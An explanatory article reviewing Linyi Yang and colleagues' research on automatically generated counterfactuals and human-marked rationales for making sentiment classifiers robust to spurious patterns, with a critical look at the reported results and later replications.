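# Linyi Yang's work on counterfactual training data and human-marked rationales

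## Spurious patterns and the idea of counterfactual training data

Linyi Yang is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with text. Yang worked first at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics at University College Dublin and then at Westlake University in Hangzhou. Yang is now an assistant professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, according to the university's *Faculty* page. The ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of papers, lists Yang's publications under *Linyi Yang*. The earliest papers listed are about financial text, later ones are about the robustness of classifiers, and recent ones are about the safety and reasoning of large language models.

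In two papers from the early part of that list, Yang and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to achieve what another group had done by paying people to rewrite reviews by hand. A text classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "positive" or "negative", to a piece of writing. It learns from labelled examples, and it can pick up words that only happen to accompany a label. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Automatically Generated Counterfactuals for Sentiment Analysis*, used software to rewrite film reviews so that their sentiment flipped, then trained classifiers on the originals and the rewrites together. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, had people mark the phrases that justify a label and used software to vary the words around them. Jinghui Lu and Yang contributed equally to the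 second paper.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence "Nolan's films always shock people, thanks to his superb directing skills". A human reader takes this as praise because of "superb", but a classifier may rely on "Nolan" or "film" if those words appeared mostly in favourable reviews during training. A word or feature that goes with a label in the training data without being a reason for it is called a spurious pattern. When the team measured how much each word affected the prediction of an ordinarily trained BERT (a language model Google released in 2018), "film" scored 0.446, "superb" 0.213 and "Nolan" only 0.028. The spurious word "film" therefore had about twice the effect of "superb", while the director's name had very little.

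Ordinary statistical learning gives no grounds for calling this a mistake, because it only requires that a feature predict the label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) instead used a definition from causal reasoning, in which an association is spurious when it arises from a common cause, so that changing the feature would not change the correct label. For example, a sentence of praise is still praise if the director's name is replaced with another. In their film reviews, a simple linear classifier treated "horror" as a strong sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. It also gave high weight to "will", "my", "script" and "minutes".

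The usual test does not catch this, because developers measure accuracy on a held-back part of the collection they trained on. This is an in-domain test, meaning that the test data come from the same source as the training data. If horror films get mostly bad reviews in the training data, they will in the held-back data too, so a classifier that relies on genre can still score well. An out-of-domain test uses data from a different source. Reviews of kitchen appliances seldom mention horror or film directors, while "awful" means much the same everywhere, so a classifier that learned opinion words should do better on them than one that learned genres. Yang and colleagues rightly call this an indirect method, because a new source also differs in vocabulary and length, and those differences alone can lower accuracy.

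### One sentence, edited two ways

A counterfactual is a copy of a text with the smallest edit that changes its correct label. For the Nolan sentence, Yang and colleagues give "Nolan's movies always bore people, thanks to his poor directorial skills". This edit is not strictly minimal, since replacing "films" with "movies" doesn't affect the sentiment. A semi-factual is an edited copy that keeps the same correct label. "Villeneuve's films always shock people, thanks to his superb directing skills" would be a semi-factual, because changing the director doesn't change the sentiment.

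Both edits weaken the link between "Nolan" and praise. The counterfactual keeps the name but reverses the label, so the name now appears once with each label and predicts neither. The semi-factual removes the name and keeps the label, so the training data includes praise that doesn't mention Nolan. A training set that combines original texts with their counterfactual versions is called counterfactually augmented data, or CAD.

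To make either edit, a person or program has to know which words determine the label. A rationale is a word or short phrase that a person judges to justify the label, here "superb". In an example from Lu and colleagues, a reviewer calls a video "100% bad" and its acting and plot "brain cell killing". Those two phrases are the rationales, but the model Lu's team examined relied on "acting and plot".

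Software also needs replacement words that fit the sentence. Both papers get them from a masked language model, such as BERT or its relative RoBERTa, which proposes words to fill a blank. Given "thanks to his ___ directing skills", such a model might rank "superb", "great" and "poor" all highly, since each is good English. The software therefore needs another way to determine whether a new word keeps or reverses the sentiment.

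### The reviews that people rewrote

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had people write their counterfactuals. They dropped the longest fifth of the training reviews in a standard collection of IMDb film reviews and drew 2,500 from the rest, half positive and half negative. They asked two workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to revise each review so that the opposite label applied, while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The researchers inspected every revision over four weeks, rejected about 2%, and kept one per review at random. Sixty reviews had no acceptable revision, which left 2,440.

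Workers reversed the sentiment of reviews in many ways. Some swapped adjectives; others put praise in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm, or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Two people editing the same review mostly changed different words, with an average overlap of 25.5%, and they agreed less as reviews got longer. So a review has no single correct counterfactual, and a dataset with one revision per review includes only one of many possible revisions.

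Tests on the revised reviews exposed the fault. A support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that weighs individual words, scored 80% on original reviews after training on other originals, but 51% on revised ones, about what guessing would achieve. Adding the revisions to its training data raised these scores to 83.7% and 87.3%. Training it on the same number of reviews, all originals, gave 85.1% and 54.3%, so using revisions instead of more originals lowered accuracy on original reviews by 1.4 points. BERT trained only on originals had a smaller gap, scoring 87.4% on originals and 82.2% on revised reviews.

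Those gains should be discounted somewhat, because the same pool of workers wrote the revised reviews for both training and testing. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell a revised review from an original 77.3% of the time, so the edits leave traces that a classifier could learn. This objection doesn't apply to the out-of-domain results. Compared with training on the same amount of original data, training with the revised reviews raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp. Of the five kinds of model they tried, only one did worse on any of these datasets, losing less than a percentage point on Amazon.

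The drawback is the labour this takes. In pilot runs, workers spent about five minutes on each revised review and earned $0.65 for it. Lu and colleagues put the bill for 2,500 revisions at over $10,000, which is too high. The $10,778.14 that Kaushik and colleagues report covered their whole study, including thousands of sentence pairs for a second task and payments to the people who checked those pairs. Two revisions of each of 2,500 reviews at $0.65 come to $3,250 in wages. Automating the job still saves money, but only about a third as much as the larger figure implies.

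### Why the revisions might help

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, looked for the mechanism in a toy model with two features. A hidden common cause $z$ influences both $x_1$, which determines the label $y$, and $x_2$, which does not:

$$x_1 = bz + u_1, \qquad x_2 = cz + u_2, \qquad y = a x_1 + u_y$$

The $u$ terms are independent random variation. $x_1$ can stand for the opinion words and $x_2$ for the genre. If both features are measured exactly, a standard least-squares fit gives $x_1$ a weight of $a$ and $x_2$ a weight of zero, so there is no spurious pattern.

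Now blur $x_1$ with measurement noise of variance $s$. The fit can no longer read the causal feature precisely, and $x_2$ becomes worth consulting because it shares a cause with $x_1$. With $a$, $b$, $c$ and all the other variances set to 1, the general formula reduces to

$$\beta_1 = \frac{3}{3+2s}, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{s}{3+2s}$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the weights on the causal and the non-causal feature. Without noise they are 1 and 0. At $s = 3$ they are equal, at one third each. As the noise grows without limit the causal weight goes to zero and the spurious one to a half. Noise on $x_2$ does the reverse: once $x_1$ is blurred, blurring $x_2$ as well sends the fit back towards $x_1$.

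Although a review's words are recorded exactly, Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on a limited sample has only a rough internal representation of what counts as praise, and that this roughness acts like noise on $x_1$. A human revision then resembles an experiment in which the editor supplies the same review with $x_1$ set both ways and $x_2$ held fixed, so that $x_2$ no longer carries any information about the label. They also consider the opposite reading, in which the writer's opinion causes the words. In that case, a model would rely on $x_2$ even without noise, but the revision still breaks the link between $x_2$ and the label.

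This implies that replacing the rationales, the words editors had marked, with random words in the training data should sharply reduce out-of-domain accuracy, while replacing the other, non-causal words should improve it, at least by comparison. The SVM's results matched this prediction. Replacing all the rationales lowered its accuracy by about 11 points in-domain and 28.7 on Yelp, while replacing all the other words lowered in-domain accuracy by about 10 points but raised Yelp accuracy by 1.5. BERT's results matched only loosely, because its Yelp accuracy fell by 31.4 points when the rationales were replaced and still fell by 13.6 when the other words were.

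Two further results were relevant to what Yang tried next. When software used the model's attention weights or gradients to pick the important words, the expected pattern did not appear. When existing "style transfer" programs, which rewrite a text in the opposite sentiment, produced the extra reviews, the classifiers did worse on every out-of-domain set than those trained on human revisions. The evidence in 2020 therefore favoured having people pick the words and revise the reviews.

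The theory is modest, and Kaushik and colleagues call it speculative. They also note that some spurious patterns hold in other domains. For example, a link between genre and sentiment learned from book reviews may well hold for audiobooks, so removing it would not help there. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) adds that editing only a few of the relevant features can make a model perform worse than it would without augmentation.

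### The shared test data

Both of Yang's papers describe models trained on the original halves of the 2,440 review pairs and tested out-of-domain on the same three sources. The 2022 paper also uses SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The sizes of the out-of-domain test sets below come from Lu and colleagues.

| Data | Use | Number of texts |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | Training, validation, in-domain test | 1,707, 245 and 488 |
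| Amazon reviews, six product categories | Out-of-domain test | 200,000 |
| Yelp reviews | Out-of-domain test | 38,000 |
| Twitter posts (SemEval-2017) | Out-of-domain test | 4,678 |
| SST-2 | Out-of-domain test, 2022 only | 2,210 |

The in-domain test has only 488 reviews. At 90% accuracy, sampling error alone can shift a score by nearly three points either way, so a one-point gap between two methods means little. Out-of-domain scores are hard to compare across papers because the 2019 sets did not have equal numbers of positive and negative texts, while later papers enforced an even split. This is one reason why BERT trained on the human revisions scores 89.4% on Yelp in the first paper and 86.6% in the next.

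### From explaining predictions to training on them

Yang had already developed a method for generating counterfactuals for another purpose. In *Generating Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Transformers in Financial Text Classification*, Yang, Kenny and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to read news about a possible merger and predict whether the deal would complete or remain a rumour. They had 4,098 items from 2007 to 2019 and tested on the 500 most recent. The best classifiers scored 89.4%, while 26 people with expertise in economics and finance scored 64% on samples of the same cases.

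To show investors why the classifier expects a deal to close, the team's software edits the news item to change the prediction. It first hides words one at a time and records how much the prediction moves. Starting with the most influential word, it uses a masked language model to suggest replacements and keeps those that also appear on a list of words favoring the opposite prediction. It repeats this until the prediction flips, and it can also delete or insert a word. In one case, changing "is considering" a merger to "is announcing" it was enough to flip the prediction. Five finance experts rated 100 of these explanations 4.35 out of 5 for plausibility and 4.00 for making sense, compared with 2.00 and 3.15 for HotFlip, an earlier word-swapping method.

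This kind of explanation succeeds whenever an edit flips the model's output, even if the edit shouldn't change the answer. One successful edit changed the value of a stake from EUR 3.00 billion to EUR 3.00 million. The second most influential word in favour of completion was "line", and "could" was among the strongest words both for and against it. These oddities help someone inspecting the classifier see what it depends on, but they would be harmful in a training set, where the edited text carries a new label that has to be correct. When Yang and colleagues used the same kind of edit to create training data in 2021, they needed rewrites that would change a human reader's verdict as well as the model's.

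## Generating counterfactual reviews automatically

To keep the new labels correct, Yang and colleagues limited the main edits to words that a sentiment dictionary lists as positive or negative. The 2021 software therefore doesn't change "film", even when the classifier relies on it heavily, unlike the earlier merger software. It deletes or replaces these positive and negative words and discards any rewrite that differs too much from the original review.

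### The algorithm, step by step

The dictionary is a pair of word lists, one positive and one negative, that Minqing Hu and Bing Liu published in 2004. The software works through a review sentence by sentence and gives each sentence the label of the whole review. In a negative review it picks out only the words on the negative list, so any praise stays unchanged. From "It is badly directed, badly acted and boring" it takes "badly", "badly" and "boring".

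It then ranks these words by a word-importance score called SCD (sampling and contextual decomposition), which Yang's team adapted from a 2019 method by Xisen Jin and colleagues:

$$\phi(w,\hat{s}) = \mathbb{E}_{s_\beta}\left[\frac{l(s_\beta;\hat{s}_\beta) - l(s_\beta\backslash p;\hat{s}_\beta)}{l(s_\beta;\hat{s}_\beta)}\right]$$

Here $w$ is the word being scored, and $p$ is the text the software masks, either $w$ alone or a phrase that opens with a negation, such as "not satisfy you". $s_\beta$ is the sentence, and $s_\beta\backslash p$ is that sentence with $p$ masked. $\hat{s}$ is the input, and $\hat{s}_\beta$ is a sequence sampled from it. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the samples so that the score depends less on one exact wording. $l$ is the classifier's output, and the score is the fraction of that output lost when $p$ is masked.

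To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a classifier gives the example sentence a 0.96 probability of being negative. Masking "boring" lowers this to 0.60, masking the first "badly" to 0.72, and masking the second to 0.84. Dividing each drop by 0.96 gives scores of 0.375 for "boring", 0.25 for the first "badly" and 0.125 for the second.

The software now makes two rewrites. The first method, RM-CT ("removing causal terms"), deletes the top-ranked word from each sentence. This works well when that word is a negation: "No laughs throughout the movie" becomes "Laughs throughout the movie". It works badly on the example, where deleting "boring" leaves "It is badly directed, badly acted and", which is ungrammatical and still negative. Even the team's published example of RM-CT is muddled. Deleting "not" turns a complaint that some films should not be remade into advice to remake them, but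 it also turns "it is not a bad film" into "it is a bad film".

The second method, REP-CT ("replacing the causal terms"), replaces every listed word, starting with the most important. It masks "boring" and uses a masked language model to generate 100 words that fit the blank. These might include "dull", "slow", "funny" and "entertaining". The software keeps the words that are on the positive list, scores them with the same equation and inserts the highest-scoring one. It then does the same for each "badly". The published result is "It is well directed, well acted and entertaining".

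Sometimes the classifier still predicts the original label. For example, the software changes "The film is pretty bad, and her performance is overacted" to "The film is pretty good, and her performance is lifelike", but the prediction stays negative because the classifier treats "her" as a sign of a bad review. The software then replaces "her" with "their" and keeps making such substitutions until the prediction flips.

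This step could strengthen the spurious link between "her" and negative reviews that the counterfactuals are meant to weaken. The version with "her" and a positive label would teach the classifier to ignore "her", but Yang and colleagues don't specify whether that version also enters the training set. If only the version with "their" does, "her" appears in the negative review but not in its positive counterpart.

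The last step compares each rewrite with its original using MoverScore, a text-similarity measure that other researchers designed to evaluate machine translation. Human revisions of the IMDb reviews averaged 0.74 and never fell below 0.55, so the team kept only rewrites that scored above 0.55. This filter removes rewrites that have lost the content of the review, but it can't detect rewrites that fail to flip the sentiment, because an unchanged review would get the highest score.

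One edit takes about 3.4 seconds with RoBERTa-Large, so editing each of the 1,707 training reviews once would take just over an hour and a half. Each classifier gets its own set of rewrites because the importance scores come from that classifier.

### BERT's results

Training BERT on both the original reviews and the automatic rewrites raised its accuracy on every test that Yang and colleagues ran. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

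| Test data | Originals only | Originals and human revisions | Originals and automatic rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, original reviews | 87.4 | 88.5 | 90.6 |
| IMDb, human-written counterfactuals | 82.2 | 95.1 | 92.2 |
| Amazon | 80.0 | 83.3 | 84.7 |
| Twitter | 72.6 | 82.8 | 83.8 |
| Yelp | 84.3 | 86.6 | 87.9 |

Models trained on the automatic rewrites did better than models trained on the human revisions on every test set except the human-written counterfactuals, where the same group of workers had written both the training and test versions.

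The retrained BERT also relied on different words. In the sentence about Nolan, the score of "film" fell from 0.446 to 0.019 and that of "superb" rose from 0.213 to 0.627, while the score of "Nolan" barely changed. In a negative sentence about a "poor film", the score of "poor" went from −0.551 to −0.999 and that of "film" from −0.257 to almost zero. This is the intended change, but the team shows it for only two sentences.

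To test what the MoverScore filter contributes, the team trained BERT on the same number of rewrites, but taken from below the filter's threshold. BERT scored 87.1% on IMDb, 79.5% on Amazon and 79.0% on Yelp, all lower than with no rewrites. Its score improved only on Twitter, by 1.2 points. So the content of the rewrites matters as well as their number.

### How far the numbers support the claims

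The in-domain lead over human revisions is small for a test of 488 reviews, where one standard error is about 1.4 points. BERT's lead of 2.1 points amounts to ten reviews, and the other five models' leads of 0.5 to 1.1 points amount to between two and six. All six models show a lead, but they were tested on the same reviews, so their results are not independent confirmations.

Yang and colleagues write that their method consistently outperforms human revisions in-domain and out-of-domain, but in their tables the SVM did better with human revisions on Amazon (79.3% against 78.6%) and marginally better on Yelp. They also write that style-transfer programs lowered accuracy for all models on all datasets, yet one of the two programs raised BERT's Twitter accuracy from 72.6% to 79.3%. If style-transfer rewrites can add nearly seven points on Twitter, the 11-point gain there is weak evidence that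 good counterfactuals are responsible.

The benefit also shrinks as models get larger. The automatic rewrites added 3.2 points to BERT-base in-domain but only 0.6 to a large version of BERT. XLNet-Large, the best model in the comparison, fell from 95.3% to 94.9%. The team suggests that larger pre-trained models may already be less sensitive to spurious patterns.

A bigger problem is that it's unclear how much data the baseline was trained on. In the out-of-domain comparison, the originals-only BERT is labeled as trained on 3.4k reviews, and according to the text, all methods had the same amount of training data. But the ablation has identical scores for a BERT labeled as trained on 1.7k. The March 2022 revision still has both labels.

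The smaller figure looks right, at least in-domain, because Kaushik and colleagues also reported 87.4% for BERT trained on the original halves of the pairs. *PairCFR* (2024), a later paper on the same data, lists 3,414 training reviews, but that total includes the revisions. A baseline trained on 3.4k original reviews would have needed reviews from outside this set.

If the baseline had half the data, some of the improvement may come from the extra data. In the 2019 tests, doubling the number of original reviews raised the SVM's in-domain accuracy to 85.1%. The automatic rewrites raised it to about 84.8%, so ordinary reviews would have worked just as well. In the out-of-domain test on Twitter, the 2019 paper reported 79.3% for a BERT trained on as many original reviews as the augmented model had in total. The automatic rewrites beat that figure by 4.5 points, compared with 11.2 points over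 the baseline, though the two Twitter test sets differ in their balance of labels.

### A retest of the same rewrites

In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) compared Yang's rewrites with their own method. They split the reviews into sentences, added 2,203 of Yang's rewritten sentences to 8,173 originals and trained RoBERTa-base 30 times from different random starts. Average accuracy was lower than without counterfactuals on seven of eight test sets, including IMDb (93.2% to 92.2%), Twitter (77.9% to 76.4%) and Yelp (94.7% to 94.2%). With 30 runs, the falls on IMDb and Twitter are too large to be chance, but some of the others could be. Human revisions in the same set-up raised Twitter accuracy to 81.3%.

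Their inspection of the rewrites suggests a reason. They judged 50 from each method without knowing which method had produced them, and found that only 24% of Yang's had flipped the sentiment. As might be expected from deleting one word, "The motorcycle is the worst part in the game" became "The motorcycle is the part in the game", and scenery that looked like "cheap theatre" became scenery that looked like "theatre". The rewrites were also closer to their originals than the human revisions were, with an average MoverScore of 0.81 against 0.70, so a filter for closeness would not have removed them.

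The 24% figure probably makes the failure rate for whole reviews look higher than it is. A long review can change sentiment even if several of its sentences don't, and Howard and colleagues counted ungrammatical rewrites as failures. They were also promoting a rival method, which reached only 46%. Still, theirs is the most direct outside test of the 2021 data, and it didn't reproduce the gains.

Other failures come from the dictionary. Yang and colleagues give the example "Watch this only if someone has a gun to your head ... maybe", which reads as a warning but contains no opinion word to replace. A fixed list also can't account for context, such as "unpredictable" being a criticism of a car's steering when it may be praise for a plot.

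### Tests of counterfactual data on other tasks

Other researchers have questioned whether counterfactually augmented data helps even when people write it. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) studied natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained RoBERTa on 8,300 examples that included human-written counterfactuals, on 8,300 ordinary examples, or on only the 1,700 originals behind the counterfactuals. On out-of-domain text, the model trained with counterfactuals did better than the one trained on the 1,700 originals but no better than the one trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. It did worse than both on sentences with an added negation.

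Huang and colleagues suggest low variety as a likely cause. The ordinary set contained 60,200 distinct four-word sequences and the counterfactual set 42,500, because a minimal edit repeats most of the original. They also assume that editing an example takes a worker about as long as writing a new one, which leaves little reason to pay for edits. Software that edits in seconds weakens this objection, but less for sentiment than for inference, because film reviews often come with star ratings, which make extra labelled reviews nearly free too.

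Nitish Joshi and He He, in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tested what happens when edits cover only some of the features that determine the label. For natural language inference, they trained RoBERTa on one type of counterfactual and tested it on others. A model trained on edits that insert words scored 79.3% on new insertions. On word replacements it scored 67.8%, below the 75.2% scored by a model trained on ordinary data. In their simplified linear model, augmentation does harm when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal, measured by the squared size of their average effect.

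This applies to Yang's method, which edits listed opinion words and negations but does not use the star ratings and sarcasm that human editors also drew on. In the method's favour, opinion words probably carry more of the signal in sentiment than any single type of edit does in inference, and Joshi and He did not test sentiment. Joshi and He propose having language models generate more varied edits and paying people to label the results. They also found, as Yang did, that stronger models benefit less. On out-of-domain inference, BERT scored about the same when trained on counterfactuals as on ordinary data (60.2% against 59.7%), but RoBERTa scored lower (70.0% against 73.8%).

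Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, examined how to find the causal words. In "This movie is excellent and marvelous", removing "excellent" changes little, because "marvelous" still makes the sentence positive. In Kindle book reviews, the average effect of a positive word was 0.547 when the other words included as many positive as negative ones, but 0.239 when they included three more positive than negative ones. A method that looks for large effects could therefore mistake a causal word for a spurious one.

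Yang's score has the same weakness, since masking "boring" leaves both uses of "badly" in place. This does limited damage because the dictionary determines the candidate words and REP-CT replaces all of them regardless of score. It affects RM-CT more, because RM-CT deletes only the highest-scoring word. Cheng and colleagues instead estimate how likely removing a word is to change the sentiment, and how likely adding it is to do so. Training with words chosen this way raised BERT's accuracy from 83.9% to 86.7% when it was trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2. They assume that a word always pushes sentiment in the same direction, but acknowledge that words like "not" break this assumption. Yang's method does treat negated phrases as units.

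### Counterfactuals from large language models

One instruction to a large language model can now replace most of Yang's pipeline. In *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the smallest change that would flip a sentence's sentiment, with "I love this movie" and "I dislike this movie" as the example. The prompt needs no dictionary, importance score or masked language model.

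Asking a language model once to rewrite a review doesn't always change the classifier's prediction. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, tested this with a BERT classifier on IMDb. A plain prompt succeeded 58.5% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter model, 68.4% with a 32-billion-parameter model and 92.4% with a 70-billion-parameter model. Telling the model which words mattered most to the classifier, much as Yang's score does, raised the success rate to 88.5% and 86.3% for the two smaller models but lowered it to 88.7% for the largest. The paper's own method returns failed rewrites to the model with feedback and stops as soon as the prediction flips. With written feedback, it succeeded at least 98% of the time with all three models.

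These figures measure how often a rewrite changes the classifier's answer, but a rewrite can do that without changing how a person would label the review. Wang and colleagues also report that training on their rewrites improved accuracy on original reviews and on human-written counterfactuals, but neither is an out-of-domain test. Results on other tasks are mixed. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), training on counterfactuals from language models generally made classifiers more robust on SIB200, a multilingual topic-classification dataset, but less robust on English inference, where Huang and colleagues had found no advantage in human-written counterfactuals.

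In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) report the experiment closest to Yang's. They argue that sentiment dictionaries miss context and produce too little variety. They had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rewrite the same IMDb reviews and then trained RoBERTa-large. Average accuracy across two IMDb test sets and four out-of-domain ones was 88.2% with originals only, 90.7% with human revisions and 93.1% with their method. Part of that lead may come from other features of the method, which also trains on copies with unimportant words blanked out and uses an extra objective that pulls those copies towards the original and pushes the counterfactuals away.

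EDA, a much simpler method published in 2019, also did well in the same comparison. It swaps, inserts and deletes words at random and substitutes synonyms, while keeping the label. It averaged 91.5%, slightly ahead of the human revisions, but scored 93.7% on the human-written counterfactuals, compared with 95.5% for the human revisions. Its edited copies are in effect crude semi-factuals, which Bae and colleagues made without human help or a large language model.

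## Training with human-marked rationales

The sentiment dictionary let the 2021 software run without people, but it limited the method to one task. A list of positive and negative words doesn't help decide whether a news item is about sport or politics, so every new task would need its own list. Even in film reviews, the listed words are not always the ones that justify the label. Lu and colleagues therefore had people mark the deciding words, which people can do in any text they are able to label. Marking a film review takes about three minutes, compared with about five for rewriting it. The team expected the approach to extend to other tasks, such as finding names in text, but the 2022 paper tests only sentiment. Yang later attempted name-finding in a method called FactMix.

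In the new method, people mark the words that matter and software changes the others. The results are semi-factuals, which keep the original sentiment, so the software no longer has to find a word that reverses it. When Howard and colleagues inspected the 2021 rewrites, they found that this step failed most often.

The method's full name is Rationales-centric Double-robustness Learning (RDL), and "double" refers to its two stages. Despite the similar name, RDL lacks the guarantee of the doubly robust estimator in statistics, which combines a model of an outcome with a model of who receives a treatment and remains unbiased if either model is correct.

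### Changing the words that don't matter

The annotators came from a crowdsourcing company. They could mark adjectives, adverbs, nouns and verbs, in phrases of up to three words, and had to mark a negated phrase such as "not great" as a whole. The team encouraged them to mark as many rationales as they could, inspected the results, and sent back 10.6% of the negative reviews and 7.6% of the positive ones. The annotators marked 5,073 rationales in 855 reviews, about six per review.

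The software stores the marks for each review as a rationale vector, with a 1 for every word that belongs to a rationale and a 0 for every other word. If an annotator marks "sad" in "The attempt at a 'lesbian scene' was sad", the vector is

$$r = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$$

The software then randomly selects 5% of the words in a review that were not marked as rationales, excluding punctuation, and uses the masked language model RoBERTa to propose replacements. Two published results are "The hint at a 'lesbian scene' was sad" and "The attempt at a 'kiss scene' was sad", which both keep the negative label. Generating seven such copies of each of 50 reviews produces 350 semi-factuals.

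The replacement words need not mean the same as the originals, although Lu and colleagues call them synonyms. One copy changes "I recommended this film a lot" to "I recommended you film a lot". Clumsy grammar does little harm if the label is still right. An opinion word that the annotator overlooked is a bigger risk, because the software may replace it with its opposite. Star ratings carry the same risk. Annotators could not mark them because other datasets use different scales, so the software can change the 8 in "8 out of 10". Such errors should be rare because only 5% of words change.

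### Correcting the model's own rationales

The low replacement rate also means that a spurious word often survives. If each copy changes 5% of the unmarked words, a given unmarked word has only about a 30% chance of changing in at least one of seven copies. The second stage uses the word-importance score from the 2021 paper to identify the words and phrases, up to three words long, that the trained model relies on. These are the model rationales, and annotators check them for two kinds of error.

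A false rationale is a phrase that influences the model but doesn't justify the label. In "Soylent Green is a wild movie that I enjoyed very much", the model relied on the film's title. The software replaces all the false rationales in a review. For this one, it produces copies in which the title becomes "Gang Orange" or "Village Spring" and the label stays positive.

A missed rationale is a phrase that justifies the label but has little influence on the model. To correct for one, the software copies the sentence containing it and adds that sentence as a new example with the label of the whole review. In one positive review, "fine" and "believable" had little influence on the model, so the sentence "Robert Urich was a fine actor, and he makes this TV movie believable" became a new example. It contains few other words from which the model can predict the label, but they include the actor's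 name, so this correction could create the kind of spurious pattern that the first correction removes.

Each review yields three new examples from the first correction and four from the second, so 100 reviews yield 700 new examples. The team retrains the model on these and the 100 original reviews, 800 examples in total.

### Accuracy with 50 or 100 reviews

To simulate a shortage of labelled data, the team trained RoBERTa-base on 50 IMDb reviews, half of them positive. They repeated this with ten random seeds, each giving a different sample. For full RDL, they added the 50 reviews about which the model was least certain. They also tested this selection method, called active learning, without rationales. The two CAD baselines used all 1,707 training reviews and one counterfactual for each. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs.

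| Training data | IMDb (in-domain) | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reviews | 88.60 ± 1.11 | 89.63 ± 1.65 | 77.28 ± 9.11 | 91.53 ± 2.06 | 79.29 ± 5.14 |
| 50 reviews + 350 random replacements | 89.65 ± 1.27 | 89.73 ± 1.26 | 79.20 ± 1.27 | 91.93 ± 2.10 | 78.89 ± 5.95 |
| 50 reviews + 350 semi-factuals | 90.16 ± 0.85 | 90.09 ± 1.79 | 80.54 ± 2.81 | 93.03 ± 1.08 | 81.26 ± 1.97 |
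| Active learning, 100 reviews | 88.64 ± 1.75 | 89.80 ± 1.91 | 78.61 ± 5.90 | 92.47 ± 0.68 | 80.50 ± 3.37 |
| Full RDL, 100 reviews + 700 new examples | 90.84 ± 0.99 | 90.51 ± 2.17 | 80.32 ± 4.31 | 93.19 ± 1.24 | 82.40 ± 2.14 |
| All 1,707 reviews | 93.23 ± 0.46 | 90.29 ± 0.57 | 71.17 ± 2.54 | 93.66 ± 0.84 | 80.23 ± 2.09 |
| Human CAD, 3,414 reviews | 92.70 ± 0.53 | 90.48 ± 1.09 | 69.98 ± 3.99 | 91.87 ± 1.09 | 80.30 ± 2.03 |
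| Automatic CAD, 3,414 reviews | 91.82 ± 0.74 | 90.46 ± 1.08 | 79.39 ± 5.37 | 91.92 ± 0.97 | 80.60 ± 3.10 |

Lu and colleagues claim significant benefits both in-domain and out-of-domain. The in-domain claim holds only against the other methods that use 50 or 100 reviews. Full RDL scored 90.84% on IMDb, compared with 93.23% for training on all 1,707 reviews, and it also trailed both kinds of CAD. In the introduction, Lu and colleagues also claim that RDL with 50 labelled reviews equals or beats full training. That is true on Twitter and SST-2, nearly true on Yelp and Amazon, and wrong by three points on IMDb.

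Full RDL's largest lead over full training is 9.15 points, on Twitter, but a model trained on 50 ordinary reviews without rationales also beats full training there, by 6.11 points. So about two-thirds of the lead could come from training on fewer film reviews. The team similarly suggests that a model that fits film reviews closely may do worse on text as different as tweets.

RDL scored 80.32% on Twitter, about ten points above human CAD's 69.98%, but this lead depends on a surprisingly weak baseline. In Yang's 2021 paper, BERT scored higher than RDL, at 82.8%, after training on the same human revisions. Howard and colleagues, who also used RoBERTa-base but trained on single sentences, got 81.3%.

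Many of the other out-of-domain leads are smaller than the spread between seeds. Full RDL beats automatic CAD by 0.93 points on Twitter, where the standard deviations are 4.31 and 5.37, and by 0.05 points on Amazon. Its 1.27-point lead on Yelp is more reliable, at about two and a half standard errors.

### How much the marking adds

Random replacement is the best check on whether the human marks matter, because it also changes 5% of the words but doesn't protect the rationales. The semi-factuals did better on all five tests, by 0.36 to 2.37 points, although none of these leads reaches 1.5 standard errors. In-domain, random replacement alone achieved two-thirds of the semi-factuals' improvement over the 50 original reviews. Some variation in the wording seems necessary, since accuracy fell on every test when the team filled the training set with exact duplicates instead.

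The semi-factuals had a clearer effect on consistency. They cut the standard deviation from 9.11 to 2.81 on Twitter and from 5.14 to 1.97 on SST-2. This matters to anyone who has only one set of 50 reviews, which could be an unlucky one. Random replacement did not steady the results on SST-2, where its standard deviation was 5.95, so the marks probably helped there. On Twitter its reported standard deviation is even lower than the semi-factuals', but this may be a copying error, because the figure is identical to the one for IMDb and two other rows in the paper's results have the same repetition.

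Evidence for the second stage is weaker. Full RDL scored higher than training with the 350 semi-factuals by 0.68 points in-domain, 1.14 on SST-2, and less than half a point on Yelp and Amazon, but it scored 0.22 lower on Twitter. None of these differences is clearly larger than chance would produce, even though full RDL used twice as many labelled reviews and a second round of human checking.

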